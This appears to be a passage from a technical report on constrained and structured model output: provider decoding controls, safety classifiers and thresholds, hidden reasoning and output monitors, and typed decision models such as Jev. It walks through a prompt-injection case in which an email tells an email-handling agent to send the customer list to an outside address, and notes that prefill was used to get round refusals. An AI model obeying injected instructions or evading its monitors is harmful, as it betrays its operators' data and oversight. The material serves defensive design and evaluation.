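A developer who streams structured output with automatic fallback needs to test what happens when the fallback model takes over partway through a record. Turning off streaming for those requests avoids this, because the fallback model then writes the whole record. The test should also confirm which part of the response contains the answer, since Anthropic inserts a marker wherever one model takes over from another.

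When a streamed response switches to a fallback model, Anthropic passes that model only the partial text. A tool call that the first model had started stays in the response, but the fallback model continues without it. Anthropic tells developers to remove that tool call before the next turn. A program that runs every tool call it finds in a response should also ignore any that come before the change of model.

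After a fallback, later turns of the same conversation can go straight to the second model for about an hour. This avoids paying for a refusal on every turn, but a different model may then write the remaining records. A developer comparing the records' accuracy should store the model's name with each one.

### Small rates over long tasks

A rate that seems negligible for one answer can matter to an agent that needs many answers to complete a task. For illustration, suppose each step has a 0.2% chance of truncation and a 0.1% chance of a false classifier stop, and that the two are independent. The chance of completing one step without interruption is

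0.998 × 0.999 ≈ 0.997

and the chance of completing 20 steps is

0.997²⁰ ≈ 0.94

About 6% of tasks would therefore stop at least once. With 100 steps, about 26% would. These rates are invented, though the 0.1% is of the same order as the refusal rates Cunningham and colleagues measured on live traffic.

In this example, halving the rate of false stops would raise the share of 20-step tasks that finish only from about 94% to 95%, because truncation causes most of the interruptions. Retries would help more, raising the share to about 97% if half of all interrupted steps succeeded on a second attempt.

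False stops probably cluster in certain kinds of tasks. An agent that investigates malware uses similar words at every step, so a classifier may stop it repeatedly, while an agent that books meeting rooms may never be stopped. For a given average rate of false stops, this clustering means that fewer tasks are interrupted, but retrying those tasks on the same model is less likely to help.

Anthropic advises developers to limit retries per request, because one turn of an agent can produce several refusals. The fallback setting does not carry over to model calls that an agent makes from inside its tools. On Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn may end with the ordinary stop reason `end_turn`, so developers also have to check `stop_details`. Otherwise the agent's program could treat the refused step as complete and move on.

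## Which decoding controls providers offer and withhold, 2023 to 2026

Safety classifiers work outside the decoding loop. Customers of a hosted service can control the loop only through the options the provider exposes. These include supplying a schema or grammar, adjusting token scores, reading the model's probabilities and writing the start of an answer. OpenAI began accepting developers' grammars with GPT-5 in 2025, while Anthropic withdrew several older controls from its new models during 2026.

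### Changing scores and reading probabilities

Logit bias adds a number to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. A bias of *b* multiplies that token's odds against all the others by exp(*b*). Take the three tokens from the start of the report, "I", "{" and "[", with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. A bias of 2 multiplies the weight of "{" by about 7.4, so its new probability is

(0.20 × 7.4) / (0.70 + 0.20 × 7.4 + 0.10) ≈ 0.65

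A large negative bias bans a token. A developer might use one to stop a chatbot from overusing a word, but they would have to find every token that can begin the word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. A large positive bias on two tokens can limit a one-word answer to yes or no. The bias stays the same for the whole request, so it is a poor substitute for a mask that changes at every step.

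Logit bias adjusts a model's token scores after the model has computed them, so a provider that offers it can no longer assume that the model's trained behaviour will appear in the output.

Token probabilities give the developer information instead of influence. The forum in the earlier example could ask for a bare category and send close calls to a moderator, such as a post that the model rates 0.52 `spam` and 0.45 `abuse`. With a mask, it matters whether the service reports probabilities from before or after masking. Suppose the model gives 0.90 to the start of a refusal, 0.06 to `allowed` and 0.02 to each of the other two categories. After masking, `allowed` has a probability of

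0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02 + 0.02) = 0.60

and looks like a moderately confident answer. The unmasked figures would have told the forum that the model wanted to do something else entirely.

Probabilities also reveal far more about a model than its text does, because they show how it ranks the alternatives at each step. Providers have restricted some of these options in response to research on recovering details of hosted models from exposed probabilities.

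OpenAI's API had logit bias by 2022, when Poesia and colleagues used it to constrain GPT-3. The sample response in OpenAI's 2024 launch post includes an empty field for token probabilities, `logprobs`. Both options belong to Chat Completions, OpenAI's older interface. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can call tools only through the newer Responses interface, so developers who move to these models have to check which of the old options still exist. Anthropic built its Messages API without logit bias or `logprobs`.

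### Writing the start of the answer

With prefill, the developer writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues from there. For example, a developer who wants a JSON record could supply `{"name": "` so that the model continues the record instead of opening with a friendly sentence. Anthropic's guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, whose sample code calls a Claude 3 model, recommended prefill for skipping introductions, enforcing JSON or XML, and keeping a character consistent in role-play.

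Prefill fixes only the opening of the response. After `{"name": "`, the model can still leave out the email address or produce invalid JSON. The drawback for the provider is that the caller writes the first tokens, where Qi and colleagues found that older models' refusal behavior was mostly concentrated.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from 4.6 onward do not accept prefill and return an error if a request ends with a partly written answer. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic introduces the Claude Opus 4.6 model* (2026). Older models still accept prefill, but fewer remain each year. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for Sonnet 4.5.

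Anthropic's stated reason is that models now follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary. For JSON, it recommends structured outputs, or asking for the format and retrying when the answer does not match. To resume an interrupted answer, the developer puts the end of the old text in a new user message and asks the model to continue. Developers had also used prefill to avoid unnecessary refusals, but Anthropic says Claude now makes better decisions about when to refuse.

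This argument is about usefulness, and Anthropic does not present the change as a safety measure. The change still affects safety because the model again writes its own first tokens.

Anthropic does not allow prefill with JSON outputs, even where it still supports prefill. The likely reason is that the grammar would have to start partway through the output, as it would when a fallback model takes over a half-written record. The service would also need a rule for prefilled text that does not fit the schema.

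### Other controls Anthropic withdrew in 2026

The table lists the main restrictions in order, with the first widely available model that each applied to.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change for developers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | Prefill returns an error |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | Changing temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Reasoning cannot be turned off, and requests to print it may be refused |
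| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Forcing the model to call a tool returns an error |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Editing the conversation before a saved piece of reasoning returns an error on every account |

Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Anthropic gives no reason in the release notes for fixing these sampling settings, but doing so may help preserve the watermark it uses to identify some models' text as AI-generated. According to one entry, text from Sonnet 4.6 may lack the watermark if the developer changes temperature, top-p or top-k, so the watermark seems to depend on how the service samples tokens. Preserving the watermark may not be why Anthropic restricted the settings, since it restricted them on Opus 4.7 more than six months before it announced watermarking for that model.

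Forced tool use made the model call a tool instead of replying in prose, which was useful for classification. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* recommends using strict tools and letting the model choose whether to call them. If the model calls a tool, the inputs will match the schema, but the developer has to rely on the prompt to get it to make the call. OpenAI still lets developers require a tool call or specify which function the model must call.

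### Grammars written by developers

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced tools that receive plain text instead of JSON, and an option to constrain that text with a context-free grammar (*GPT-5 New Params and Tools*). Because the text isn't wrapped in JSON, a model can send a Python script to a tool without escaping quotation marks and line breaks. On 22 August, Microsoft (2025) published a demonstration in which GPT-5, running on Microsoft's own service, used one such tool to run SQL and another to run Python.

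Developers write the grammar as a regular expression or in Lark, the notation of a Python parsing library. OpenAI enforces it with llguidance. Some Lark features, such as patterns that look ahead in the text, do not work, and the service may reject a grammar that is too complex.

One of OpenAI's examples is a tool that saves a time, with a pattern that accepts `August 7th 2025 at 10AM`. The pattern requires a month name, one or two digits, an optional ending such as "th", a four-digit year, and an hour from 1 to 12 followed by AM or PM. It would also accept `February 99rd 2025 at 10AM`, because it doesn't check whether the date exists. The tool's description, which the model reads, specifies a 24-hour format, but the mask allows only output that matches the pattern, so the model can't follow that instruction.

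A grammar can also require something the prompt didn't request. FuriosaAI's *Structured Output*, the documentation for a chip maker's model-serving software, includes an example in which a model is prompted to show the usernames in a table, using a small SQL grammar. Each query must select one of two columns and limit the results to user number 1, 2 or 3. The model therefore has to pick one of six queries, each of which returns data for a single user number, and the example's check passes whichever it picks.

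A Lark grammar consists of patterns, which match small pieces of text such as numbers and words, and rules, which combine those pieces. The software matches each piece as far as it can before it applies any rule, so if a grammar defines free text as one piece and a closing word `END` as the next, the free text may absorb `END` as well. OpenAI recommends putting the free text and its boundaries into one pattern with a maximum length.

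OpenAI also warns that a model under a difficult grammar can produce very long or repetitive output that is valid but wrong. This is the expected result of masking when a grammar leads a model into text it would rarely write. OpenAI suggests tightening the grammar, explaining it and adding examples in the prompt, and raising the model's reasoning effort.

A developer's grammar can describe almost any notation, so the provider can predict somewhat less about what its model will write. The provider still controls the decoding engine and the limits on grammar complexity. The grammar constrains only the tool's input, and by default the model can respond without calling the tool, so it can still decline a request in ordinary prose.

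If a developer leaves the `strict` setting out of a function definition on OpenAI's Responses interface, the service tries to convert the schema into one it can enforce. If that fails, it accepts the schema without enforcing it and reports `strict: false`. Developers who rely on enforcement can set `strict: true` to get an error instead.

Anthropic has no comparable feature for whole grammars. Its structured outputs take JSON schemas, and Anthropic supports simple text patterns inside them.

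### Reasoning fields

In its 2024 launch post, OpenAI suggested giving the model a separate field for its chain of thought to improve the final answer. The sample schema has a list named `reasoning_steps` followed by `answer`, and the sample question is whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Separate fields also let a program show users only the answer. GPT-4o, the model in the example, did not reason separately before answering, so a field in the output was the natural place for intermediate steps.

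A similar schema could cause a refusal if sent to one of Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic introduced the `reasoning_extraction` category with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, for requests it blocks under its terms of service on reverse engineering and duplicating model outputs. Its list of common triggers includes a field named `reasoning`, `thinking` or `trace` in JSON output or in a tool's input. It also includes a scratchpad that the model fills in before answering, a running log of the model's reasoning, and any request for the full reasoning.

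OpenAI's advice was about answer quality on a model with no hidden reasoning to protect, while Anthropic's restriction is meant to prevent copying. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes distillation campaigns, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs without permission, often collecting them through thousands of fake accounts. It says the reasoning is an especially valuable target, and that models trained this way can gain new abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

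Anthropic still permits a short explanation, the evidence behind a result, or a summary of the actions the model took. A developer could replace OpenAI's two fields with these:

```json
{
  "evidence": {
    "type": "string",
    "description": "The facts that support the answer, in one or two sentences."
  },
  "answer": { "type": "string" }
}
```

Renaming the field may not be enough, because the request for reasoning can also appear in the system prompt or in a tool's description. The developer has to check those too.

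A short explanation gives the model less room to reason than a full list of steps. This matters little if the model has already reasoned before it begins the record. It could matter more on Sonnet 5.5, where Anthropic lets developers turn off that earlier reasoning. A developer who does so to save time and also keeps the explanation brief may lose accuracy because the model answers too soon.

### Whether the grammar covers hidden reasoning

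Claude's reasoning arrives in "thinking blocks", separate from the text block that contains the JSON. Anthropic does not specify whether the grammar applies to both. It almost certainly applies only to the text, because Anthropic offers structured outputs on all its models, including several that always reason, and a schema such as the forum's has no field for free-form reasoning. OpenAI advises raising the reasoning effort when a grammar causes problems, which suggests that its models also reason outside the grammar.

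People who run their own models can choose for themselves where the grammar starts to apply. The trigger formats described in XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* let them start it at the marker that ends the model's reasoning.

Unconstrained reasoning can also help an output monitor. It might show that the model mistook a threat for a quotation from a film, which the monitor could not learn from a record containing only `{"category": "allowed"}`. If a grammar also constrained the reasoning, the mask would have determined part of the monitor's evidence.

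On Anthropic's service, a customer's monitor has access to much less text than Anthropic's own monitor could have. Anthropic encrypts the thinking blocks it returns to customers. On Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it never returns the raw reasoning, only a summary if the developer asks for one, and the summary may omit important details. The model writes the `evidence` field as part of its answer, so that field may not match the reasoning that produced the answer and can't replace it.

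A monitor can also lose its input without triggering an error. On Opus 5.5, the short notes the model writes between tool calls now arrive in thinking blocks, which are empty by default. A company that used those notes to follow an agent's work would receive nothing until it changed the display setting. Anthropic warns about this effect on progress updates.

The provider can, in principle, read everything the model generates, including its reasoning. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on Fable 5 while it generates a response, but does not say whether they cover the reasoning. The Qwen Team found harmful content harder to detect in reasoning than in finished answers, so access to the reasoning would not be enough to make detection easy.

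### Running the model yourself

Someone who downloads an open-weight model has all these controls. They can bias any token, record every probability, write the opening of an answer and print the raw reasoning. They can also replace the sampler with their own code, which neither company's service allows. ASAp needs this level of access, as does the version of the side-branch refusal check that reads the model's internal state.

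Much of this takes little programming. For example, the operator of FuriosaAI's software chooses XGrammar or llguidance when starting the server, and each request can then specify a list of choices, a regular expression, a JSON schema or a grammar.

Customers can also override the operator's choice of engine in individual requests. This helps when one engine cannot handle a schema, but Kurup found that engines enforce different rules. An operator who depends on a particular rule should therefore check the finished output or remove the engine setting from customers' requests before they reach the server.

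The operator also has to supply the protections that a hosted service includes. This involves choosing a safety classifier, setting its thresholds, paying for the computation and deciding what the program receives when the classifier stops a response. Open-weight classifiers such as Qwen3Guard make this feasible for a small team. But no provider is watching for misuse across thousands of accounts, so an operator who opens the server to the public also takes on that work.

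### The arguments for wider and narrower access

Supporters of wider access emphasise reliability and convenience. OpenAI describes a grammar as a contract that ensures the model produces only valid strings, and Microsoft says plain-text tool calls simplify development and allow richer interactions. Researchers also have reason to want wider access, as Geng and colleagues could not use hosted models in their 2023 grammar experiments because access was too limited.

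Anthropic makes two arguments for narrower access, which rest on different kinds of evidence. One is that prefill is no longer needed, which developers can test by comparing their old prompts with structured outputs. This is probably right for most JSON, but it is less convincing for someone who needs the model to continue a half-finished text word for word, because a request in a user message cannot guarantee that.

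The claim about distillation is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic says that editing earlier turns is a common and publicly documented technique for copying its models' reasoning, and that this abuse is most concentrated among new accounts. It gives no figures for how much copying occurs or how much the new check prevents. Anthropic first applied the check to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, which fits its statement about new accounts, and then extended it to every account that uses Fable 5.2.

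Ordinary developers bear some of the burden. Anthropic acknowledges that developers can have legitimate reasons to edit a conversation, such as condensing old turns or changing the available tools, and it provides new ways to do both. Developers who do not want to rewrite their applications can have the service drop the affected reasoning, but this may greatly increase output tokens.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in preventing others from copying its models, and the same restrictions serve both that interest and safety. If a competitor trained on Claude's reasoning and added strong safeguards of its own, the safety argument for the restrictions would be much weaker, but Anthropic's terms would still forbid the training.

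Open-weight models weaken the case for some restrictions more than others. Customers denied prefill on a hosted model can still use it on a downloaded one, so withholding it protects only against what the hosted model can do and the downloaded one cannot. Open-weight models do less to weaken the case for hiding reasoning, because nobody can get Claude's reasoning from another company's model.

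## Using constrained output as a safety measure, 2023 to 2026

Developers can also use constraints to limit the harm a model does when it makes a mistake or someone misleads it. For example, a step that can output only one of four words cannot pass on a paragraph of instructions. Many safety classifiers similarly output only fixed labels, because a program can act on a label more easily than on an explanation.

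### What an email can pass to the next step

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle incoming email. The first step reads each message and sends a result to a second step, which can search the customer database and write replies. The messages come from strangers, and some may contain text meant to take control of the agent, an attack called prompt injection.

In the first version, the schema has one field, `summary`, which accepts any text. An email contains an ordinary question about an invoice and an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. An accurate summary might repeat the instruction. The second step would then receive it inside a valid JSON object and might act on it.

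In the second version, the developer replaces the summary with a required `category` field. Like the field in the forum's schema, it accepts only values from a fixed list, here `invoice`, `meeting`, `complaint` and `other`.

Whatever the email contains, the second step now receives one of four words. A choice among four options carries at most 2 bits of information. A 200-token summary with 100,000 tokens available at each step could carry up to

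200 × 16.6 = 3,320 bits

The request for the customer list no longer reaches the second step, but the email can still influence which label the model picks, and the model can misread an honest message. If the label `complaint` triggers an automatic refund, applying it wrongly costs money. The developer has to consider what would happen if every label were wrong, and require approval for expensive actions.

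The protection also depends on keeping the original email away from the second step. If that step needs the email to write a reply, it receives the free text anyway. The company could then have a separate step, with no access to the database, write the reply.

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends structured outputs between steps for this reason, listing enums, fixed schemas and required field names as ways to eliminate free-form channels. Enums do this, but a fixed schema can still carry any sentence in a free-text field such as `summary`. OpenAI acknowledges that structured outputs and isolation "don't fully remove" the risk, and tells developers to keep human approval on for tools that read or write data. It gives no figures for how much the risk falls.

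Free text can also return through features that developers add for other reasons. A reasoning field before the label may improve accuracy, but it gives the email a way to reach the next step. So does OpenAI's `refusal` field, which contains prose written by a model that has just read the email. The program should pass on only the label:

```python
allowed = {"invoice", "meeting", "complaint", "other"}
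label = record.get("category")
next_input = label if label in allowed else "needs_review"
```

This check closes the channel even if the model runs without a mask. The mask reduces the number of outputs that the check rejects.

Some steps need to output more than a label. For an invoice, the schema could allow an amount, a date and a supplier from the company's list. A text pattern can require a bank account number to have the right number of digits, but a fraudster's account number would match it too, so ordinary code should compare the account number with the one on file.

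### Limiting what generated code and plans can do

A grammar can apply the same idea to code. Suppose a delivery company's chatbot writes database queries, and the grammar allows only these:

```text
query  = "SELECT " column " FROM orders WHERE id = " number
column = "status" | "delivery_date"
number = one to eight digits
```

No query in this language can delete an order or read the customer table, even if a message has misled the model. But the model can look up a stranger's order, because the grammar accepts any order number. Database permissions can prevent that, and they also cover queries that bypass the mask.

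Permitted code is not always correct or safe. In the web API tests by Maninger and colleagues, the constraints ruled out illegal calls, but most complete calls were still wrong. The constraints came from the services' specifications, which describe every call a service accepts, including any that delete data.

Robot plans can also have rules about order. Suppose a household robot accepts the commands `pick(object)`, `put_down()` and `go(room)`, and must never carry a knife into the nursery. An automaton can enforce this by tracking whether the robot is holding the knife. After `pick(knife)`, the mask blocks `go(nursery)` until the plan contains `put_down()`.

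The guarantee covers the written plan and assumes that the names in the plan match the real objects. If the robot's camera identifies the knife as a spoon, the mask allows the trip. The mask also cannot account for a child who walks into the kitchen after the model finishes the plan. The robot needs a controller that checks the surroundings as the robot moves.

More fundamentally, a grammar that checks only the query cannot separate harmful requests from harmless ones when they differ only in purpose. A customer might request a delivery date to know when to be home, and a burglar might request the same date to know when a parcel will be on the doorstep. Both requests produce the same query, so the grammar must accept both or reject both.

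In a general-purpose programming language, a grammar can ban the name of a function that deletes files, but other code may have the same effect. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A small language with a short list of permitted actions avoids this problem, though it excludes many useful programs.

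### From a label to a score

Judging purpose requires context, which is why services use safety classifiers. Fixed labels suit these classifiers because the service has to turn each judgement into an action, such as blocking a message or sending it to a reviewer. Researchers can also compare labels directly with human decisions. Labels are also quick to produce. IBM's Granite Guardian models, for example, can return a score with or without first writing out their reasoning.

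If a language model has to answer `safe` or `unsafe`, and each label is one token, masking all other tokens lets the probability of `unsafe` serve as a score. With logits of 1 for `unsafe` and 2 for `safe`, the score is about 0.27, so `safe` is more probable, but the model still gave substantial weight to `unsafe`.

The score can also reflect how the developer asked the question. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) notes that label probabilities carry biases from the wording and order of the options. One way to correct for this is to measure the model's preference on an input with no content. Suppose the model gives `unsafe` 0.7 and `safe` 0.3 for an empty message, and 0.6 and 0.4 for a real one. Dividing the second pair by the first and rescaling gives `unsafe` a score of

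(0.6 / 0.7) / (0.6 / 0.7 + 0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.39

The model therefore considered the real message less suspicious than an empty one, although its uncorrected answer was `unsafe`.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) gives an example in which every failure scores 0.40 and every acceptable case scores 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 separates the two groups, while the common default of 0.50 misses every failure. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, so lowering the threshold catches more failures but usually raises more false alarms.

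If the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold depends only on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *M* be the cost of missing a harmful message and *F* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking a message with probability *p* of harm is worthwhile when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold is 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.9 if the reverse is true. A service can also use two thresholds, automatically removing messages that score above the higher one and sending those that score between the two to human reviewers.

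This calculation requires the classifier's scores to be calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of messages scored 0.9 are harmful. A classifier that ranks messages well may still be poorly calibrated, so developers need their own labelled examples to set a threshold. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that no common standard exists for evaluating such classifiers, which makes published scores hard to compare.

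### A model that gives only structured answers

On 15 September 2026, TypeSafe opened early access to Jev, a model that produces no text. Diogo Almeida, a former OpenAI researcher, founded TypeSafe with Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng, according to *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026). A developer sends Jev some material and one or more typed questions. A Choice question selects from named options, a Score question places the material on a scale, and a Noul question returns the probability that the answer is yes. The email agent could ask a Choice question with its four labels and a Noul question about whether the email tries to give the agent instructions.

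In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) claims that Jev answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds, makes no type errors, gives calibrated probabilities and "can't" hallucinate. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free. At that price, processing a million emails of 1,000 tokens each would cost $42.

The claim about types is plausible because the developer defines the possible answers in advance. The claim about hallucination depends on a narrow definition of the term. Goedecke (2026), in *Jev means structured output is interesting again*, points out that Jev can still pick the wrong option, such as calling the sky red, which is the same kind of error as the wrong label in the email example. Jev also cannot refuse in words, so a developer who wants it to decline a question has to include refusal as an option.

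In its own evaluation, TypeSafe used the average answer of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 as the reference. Agreement with two other models is weaker evidence than agreement with verified answers, since all three could make the same mistake. According to *ハルシネーション排除、最大200倍高速*, an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT, the company reported a speedup of up to 193.6 times and a cost reduction of up to 444.6 times.

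The comparison models also had to return structured output through TypeSafe's adapter. Goedecke objects that this made them write a JSON object one token at a time. Anyone with an ordinary open-weight model could instead prefill everything up to the answer and generate a single constrained token. Goedecke expects this to provide most of Jev's speed, although training a model specifically for such answers may still help.

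Within a few weeks, about ten competitors, including OpenAI, Cloudflare and AWS, released similar products, according to *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026). *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) describes another from Microsoft. In a test of eight such models by Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, Bennett found that the leading models had similar accuracy but differed in delay, cost and sensitivity to the wording of a question.

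### What outside tests found

TypeSafe has published no results on public benchmarks and has not disclosed Jev's architecture or training data, according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence. Outside tests therefore matter more than usual, and several of them measured calibration using expected calibration error. To calculate it, testers group answers by their stated probability and average the gap between that probability and how often the answers were right, so a perfect score is zero.

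*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) compares Jev with two open-weight models. The first row below gives the average across 33 datasets, and the second covers yes-or-no questions where several labels can apply to one item.

| Calibration error | Jev | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 33 datasets | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.184 |
| Several labels per item | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

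Jev was no better calibrated than the Qwen model. On single yes-or-no questions, Jev's probabilities were slightly too low, so many items whose correct answer was yes scored below 0.5. A safety filter with the default threshold would miss them. With several labels per item, all three models predicted yes too often.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested Jev on 31 benchmarks as a detector of alignment failures, cases where an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Jev's calibration error was 0.047 with all benchmarks pooled, but the median error on individual benchmarks was 0.168. If Jev had been perfectly calibrated, that median would have been 0.074.

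Pooling datasets can hide errors that cancel out. If a model's scores average 0.30 on each of two equal-sized datasets, but 15% of the items in one are harmful and 45% in the other, the average matches the pooled rate of 30% but is off by 15 percentage points on each dataset. A developer normally has one kind of traffic, so the error on individual benchmarks is more useful.

Jev ranked items much better than it estimated their probabilities. In half the benchmarks, a randomly chosen failure scored higher than a randomly chosen acceptable case at least 90% of the time. Keeping only the half of the decisions with scores furthest from 0.5 raised the median accuracy from 79.3% to 93.3%. *Just Ask Jev* suggests sending the least confident decisions to a person or another model.

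The scores are coarse, which is a problem when harm is rare. *Typed Decision Models* reports that Jev returns probabilities in steps of 0.01, with no value below 0.01 in 2.4 million answers. If missing a harmful message were 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the best threshold would be 0.001. Every message would score above that, so the service would block them all. Jev also changed 4 of 510 labels when given the same input again, which could matter for messages near a threshold.

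*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), published by Red Hat on 2 October 2026, compares Jev with Red Hat's own guardrail products on safety performance, cost and delay, so Red Hat has an interest in the outcome. For a buyer, part of the difference depends on where the software runs. TypeSafe generally measured Jev's response times from the American West Coast, where it hosts Jev, and customers further away may wait longer. A customer that runs a guardrail on its own servers avoids this network delay and keeps its data in-house, but pays for the hardware even when it is idle.

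In *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, the email security company Abnormal tested 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails based on difficult cases. Each model had to decide whether an email was an attack, assign it to one of four categories and name the type of attack. Jev was the best calibrated.

Jev was not the best filter, despite its calibration. Abnormal removes suspected attacks from customers' inboxes, so it wants at least 99% of the emails it removes to be real attacks. At that precision, most of the models caught only a small fraction of attacks, and Jev was competitive "on price alone". OpenAI's Decisions API did much better. Kev-4B, a small open model, had the highest result after Abnormal trained it further for about $200. The training raised the share of attacks it caught from 7% to 66%, though the uncertainty ranges are too wide to be sure that it beat the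 best large model. The training also made it much worse at naming the type of attack.

The 99% figure assumes that half of all emails are attacks. At that level, a filter that catches 66% of attacks also removes about 0.67% of harmless emails. As with streaming classifiers, most of what it removed would be legitimate if attacks were rare. With one attack in 1,000 emails, it would remove about ten legitimate messages for every attack it caught. A company would need a much higher threshold, or a cheaper filter in front that passes on only suspicious mail.

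How a developer divides up the questions can also affect the results. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* reports one engineer's test of Jev as a check on 130 computer commands. Splitting one vague judgement into separate questions and combining the answers in code cut false alarms from 14.5% to 1.8%. The engineer did not run the same questions through a conventional classifier, so the test does not show how much of the improvement required Jev.

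The same engineer tested Jev on 1,105 cases from InjecAgent, a set of prompt injection tests for agents. Its confidence was at least 90% in 41.1% of cases (about 454), and it made no errors in those. An error rate of 0.5% would still produce no errors in 454 cases about one time in ten. The other 58.9% of cases would need a different check before the agent could act.
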